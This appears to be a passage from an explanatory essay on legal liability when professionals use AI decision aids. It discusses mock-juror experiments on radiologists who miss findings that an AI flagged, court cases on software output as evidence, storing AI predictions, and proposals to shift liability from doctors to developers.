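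The experiment also shows a limit of the SCHUFA test. The professionals ignored the AI's ratings so often that a court would be unlikely to find that they drew strongly on those ratings. Yet a weak influence can harm many people. If a bank chooses between a man and a woman 1,000 times, and a biased AI lowers the number of women chosen from 500 to 450, 50 women lose a loan. None of them could show that the recommendation decided her case, so they would have to rely on discrimination law and on figures that only the bank is likely to hold.

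Green's criticism applies only partly to the AI Act. He was writing about governments, and the Act also requires developers to manage risks, test their systems and meet standards of accuracy, so it does not depend on overseers alone. The SCHUFA ruling supports his view in one respect, because the court did not let a human decision at the bank excuse the agency. Still, Article 14 requires developers to make oversight possible but does not clearly require a bank to show that its own officers catch errors.

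Regulators will soon have a chance to ask for such evidence. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has chosen automated recruitment decisions as the focus of its coordinated enforcement in 2027. Fines can be large, and *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22. Regulators would learn little from an employer's written policy on human review, and more from how often recruiters reject the candidates a system ranks low, how often they do so when they cannot see the ranking, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch.

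## Who is blamed when a doctor and an AI disagree

A malpractice case concerns one patient, whereas regulators can check a recruiter's use of AI across thousands of decisions. Suppose software flags a possible bleed on a brain scan, but the radiologist sees none. The bleed is real, and the patient suffers brain damage. The radiologist might have missed it without the software too, but in experiments, people acting as jurors were more likely to find a radiologist at fault when the software had caught what the radiologist missed. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that few legal precedents exist, so much of the evidence on how juries might react comes from these experiments.

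### The same mistake, with and without AI

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues published the main experiment in the journal *NEJM AI* in June 2025. They gave 1,334 US adults two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist misses a bleed on a stroke patient's brain scan and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist misses a lung cancer and the patient dies. According to 2 Minute Medicine, participants answered a single yes-or-no question, whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient.

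The researchers randomly assigned participants to five conditions. In one, the radiologist worked without AI. In the other four, the AI had either flagged the abnormality or, like the radiologist, found nothing, and for each of these outcomes one group learned the AI's error rate and another did not. The table gives results for the brain bleed, mostly from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

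| What jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50% |
| The AI also found nothing, with its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every row of the table. Jurors' support for the patient rose by about 17 percentage points when the AI flagged what the radiologist had missed, and fell by only about 6 when the AI missed it too. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided with the patient's family when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when the AI had also missed it.

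In the fifth condition, where the AI flagged the abnormality, learning its error rate made jurors more favourable to the radiologist. Bernstein told Brown University that people tend to think of AI as magic, and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. This does not explain the drop from a half to a third in the table, because there the radiologist and the AI agreed. Those jurors had learned the false omission rate, the share of the AI's all-clears that are wrong. A low rate may have persuaded them that a careful radiologist could also miss a bleed that the software missed.

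### Looking twice

In a follow-up published in March 2026, the same group tested whether the order of reading matters. The 282 mock jurors read about a brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had missed (Penn State, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

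Nearly 75% of jurors found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. The 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the first experiment, although the two experiments used different participants.

AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. This explanation fits poorly, because the radiologist overruled the machine in both versions. Jurors may instead have thought that two readings showed more care.

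The second reading did not help the patient, since the radiologist missed the bleed both times. Answering first also did not improve accuracy in the German heart-sound trial. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading for legal protection without catching more bleeds, and would have to find time for the extra reading. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Radiology Workflow*, from the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, describes a similar arrangement as acceptable, with the radiologist reading first while AI runs in the background.

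A radiologist can also avoid blame by ordering more tests. Suppose fear of a lawsuit is her only reason for ordering a follow-up scan, and without AI she orders one whenever she puts the chance of a bleed at 2% or more. If an AI flag raises the chance that a juror will blame her for a missed bleed from 56% to 73%, her cut-off falls to about 1.5%. Patients then bear the worry and discomfort of the extra scans. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 respondents said they worried about their legal position when they overrode the software.

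### When doctors judge other doctors

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested a case on 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) reused it in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* to compare 248 German hospital physicians with members of the public in Germany and the United States. German courts usually rely on medical experts whom they appoint themselves, so other doctors' opinions matter more there than laypeople's.

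In the case, a patient with ovarian cancer is harmed after her doctor chooses either the standard chemotherapy dose or a non-standard one. The hospital's AI had recommended one of the two. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same choice.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
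|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

US adults rated the doctor about 0.4 points higher when the AI agreed, whichever dose the doctor chose. Among German physicians, the AI's agreement made the clearest difference when the doctor departed from standard care. The German public rated non-standard doses almost the same with or without the AI's support. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so even a doctor who disagreed with the AI seemed fairly reasonable to most people.

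Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that fear of liability need not stop doctors from following an AI, even when it recommends unusual treatment. They found that accepting and rejecting such advice were statistically equivalent in all three groups. Among physicians, though, the 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.12 points in favour of rejecting the advice to 0.67 in favour of accepting it. The upper end is almost as large as the 0.72-point penalty for rejecting standard advice, so calling the two choices equivalent is somewhat too strong.

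### What a mock jury leaves out

Bernstein's participants answered one question about a written case, without hearing rival experts, receiving a judge's instructions or arguing with one another as real jurors do. They also did not have to decide whether an earlier diagnosis would have helped the patient, which a plaintiff has to prove. A result of 73% therefore doesn't mean that a radiologist has a 73% chance of losing. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, according to Penn State, although lawyers may negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

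All the experiments begin with a patient who has already been harmed, so they leave out the patients whom AI protects. Suppose a radiologist would miss 10 bleeds a year working alone and 5 with AI, including 3 that the AI flagged and 2 that it also missed. If every patient sued and a single mock juror decided each case, she could expect to lose 5.6 cases without AI and about 3.2 with it. A miss is harder to defend when the AI flagged the bleed, but using AI could still reduce the number of cases she loses.

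### A prediction as evidence in court

A patient's lawyer will want to use a flag that a radiologist saw and dismissed. Software output can also reach a jury when no one saw it at the time of the diagnosis. In *Gray v. Fairview Gen. Hosp.* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2004), Diane Gray had sued, claiming that a radiologist missed signs of cancer on a 1998 mammogram. For the trial, a defence expert ran the mammogram through computer-aided detection, early software that marks suspicious areas, and it marked nothing. He testified that when the software leaves calcium deposits unmarked, the chance that none are malignant is over 99%. The jury found for the radiologist.

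On appeal, Gray's lawyers argued that the software's result was hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. The court disagreed, because hearsay has to come from a person. It did not decide whether the software was reliable, since her lawyers had not objected on that ground at trial. Ridley's *CAD results as evidence in Ohio trial may open door* describes a journal article that presents the ruling as accepting the results as "reliable supportive evidence". That overstates the ruling, and two of the article's three authors were the defence lawyer and the expert witness.

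After *Gray*, a hospital cannot assume that hiding a prediction will keep the prediction out of court. Someone could run the software on the same scan years later, although a newer version might give a different answer. If the hospital hid a correct warning, the clinician could reasonably say they never saw it, but the patient's lawyer could ask why the hospital hid it. The argument against the hospital appears to be untested. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds little case law even on the basic questions of duty and causation for AI tools.

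Deleting predictions carries a different risk. In 2005, AuntMinnie asked lawyers and radiologists whether to keep the marks that detection software made on mammograms. Matthew Freedman, a radiologist with experience as an expert witness, advised keeping them, because a missing record looks like an attempt to hide something. Saved marks might also show that the software had marked a spot other than the cancer. Leonard Berlin, another radiologist, and the lawyer Thomas Greeson saw no legal duty to keep the marks. They pointed out that the software could mark a spot on one run and not on the next, so a saved mark might be a fluke.

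Sources still disagree about whether to keep an AI's output. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* advises against permanently storing it unless a physician has incorporated it into the usual reporting process. James Flynn, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, asks whether the output materially informed or documented a clinical decision, and warns that keeping too much also creates legal exposure. However, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) argues that English courts may draw adverse inferences when a party fails to preserve or disclose information within its control.

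A hidden prediction might not belong in the patient's notes under Flynn's test, because it informed no one. But a hospital that deletes the prediction can't find out whether hiding it did harm. Flynn accepts that supporting material such as confidence scores may be useful for audits, so keeping hidden predictions in a separate log would be a sensible compromise. A court might still order the hospital to hand over the log.

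Keeping a record of an AI's results may change what doctors decide. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions. The AI was a sham, and it wrongly reported an abnormality on eight X-rays of patients without cancer. Without AI, the radiologists recommended a needless follow-up scan for 51.4% of these. The figure rose to 80.5% when they believed the AI's results would be deleted and 86.0% when they believed the results would stay on file.

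Most of the increase came from the wrong prediction, and storage made a much smaller difference. The analysis covered only five radiologists, so the gap between 80.5% and 86.0% amounts to about two of 40 readings. The radiologists also could not be sued, and a real threat of legal action might have a larger effect.

### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they only partly control fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator's role is to protect the technology by absorbing the blame. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, much of the blame fell on the operators. A valve was stuck open, but a light on their control panel showed only that the system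 had sent a signal to close it.

Bettelheim cites a Johns Hopkins analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* that reported a similar pattern with medical AI, in which people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers think this is because people believe the physician controls how the technology is used. Bernstein's experiments are consistent with Elish's idea but do not test it, because participants could only find for or against the radiologist and could not blame the developer or the hospital.

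Elish's term also fits some doctors better than others. A radiologist who sees the flag and has the scan and the time to look again has considerable control over the outcome, and blaming her for a careless second look may be fair. Clinicians whose hospital has hidden the flag have much less control and may not know what they are missing. If they take the blame for that miss, they are in the position Elish describes.

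### A faulty model or a faulty display

Suppose two patients have brain bleeds. The model is badly wrong about the first, giving a 5% chance of a bleed. It gives the second a 90% chance, but the radiologist never sees this prediction because the display rule shows only those above 95%. The table sets out how a legal claim might proceed in each case, although courts have settled little of this.

| Legal route | Model gives 5% | Display hides 90% |
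|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | Was it reasonable for the radiologist to accept the low figure? | Did the radiologist read the scan carefully, and was it reasonable for the hospital to use that cut-off? |
| US product liability | Did the developer design the model badly or fail to warn of its limits? | Did the developer set the cut-off or fail to warn of its effect? |
| US rule on discriminatory tools | Do the model's errors fall more heavily on a protected group? | Does the cut-off hide more warnings for a protected group? |
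| EU Product Liability Directive | Is the model less safe than people are entitled to expect? | Is the product unsafe because of its display, and who set the cut-off? |

A doctor sued for malpractice can't always blame a machine. Many US courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors for errors that began with a manufacturer or technician, though hospitals have their own duty to provide safe equipment. Berz argues that English doctors should have a duty to rely on an AI only if their institution has endorsed it and given them enough information to judge its output. On that view, if a hospital hides predictions or the reasons for them, it is harder to fault its doctors for not following the AI.

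The closest US case on a faulty display concerned ordering software that made no predictions. A surgeon at a Virginia hospital wanted a patient's blood oxygen monitored continuously after an operation. Boranian (2022) explains that the surgeon chose "once" and "daily" from the software's menus, which defaulted to 10:00 each day. The order therefore took effect the next morning, and the patient suffered brain damage. The confirmation screen had correctly shown the time.

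In *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), a patient's grandmother settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer, and sought $50 million from the software company. The Fourth Circuit revived her claim, holding that there was enough evidence to argue that the company had failed to warn users. One of the three judges dissented, and the opinion is unpublished and does not bind later courts. Even so, it suggests that a patient may be able to sue a developer over a misleading screen when the software has made no calculation error. The developer would have a stronger defence if the hospital chose the setting.

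The US rule on discriminatory tools, 45 CFR 92.210, forbids healthcare providers and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through the tools they use to support decisions about patient care. Since 1 May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the wider regulation's extension to gender identity, but left the duties concerning race, age and disability in place.

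The general ban seems broad enough to cover a display rule that hides more warnings about Black patients than about others. The duty to look for such problems is narrower. A hospital might never examine the effects of a 95% cut-off if neither the cut-off nor the model uses race as an input.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient does not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent, but must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. A court can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. Courts also consider the product's design and presentation, which should include what appears on the screen.

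If the developer shipped the 95% cut-off as a default, the patient could argue that the whole product was defective, even if the model was accurate. A hospital can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the software outside the developer's control, but probably not if it only picks a setting the developer offered. In that case, the patient would have to sue the hospital under national negligence law. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property or data, so someone whose only loss was being refused a loan could not claim under it.

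### Who should pay instead of the doctor

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*). It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance data. The mock jurors blamed a radiologist more for missing a finding when an AI had caught it, which supports part of the association's case. Mello and Guha (2024) write that excessive fear of liability can make physicians and hospitals too cautious about adopting useful tools.

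The American College of Radiology takes a different position. Its practice parameter states that practices and their physicians ultimately bear responsibility and liability for the care they provide. Developers could use the same argument against the association, since they do not choose a hospital's cut-off, train its staff or decide how long a radiologist has for each scan. Requiring developers to disclose performance data is easier to justify, because jurors who knew the AI's error rate judged radiologists less harshly.

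Patients have the most to lose from a badly drafted shield. Suing a developer can be harder than suing a doctor, because the patient may have to show how a model or screen led to the doctor's decision. A shield would also protect a doctor who ignored a clear and correct warning, unless the law excluded carelessness. A shield limited to harm from "AI products" might not cover a doctor whose hospital had set up the display badly. In the example of the hidden 90%, the developer could say its model had worked, and the patient would need the hospital's records to show that the radiologist never saw the warning.
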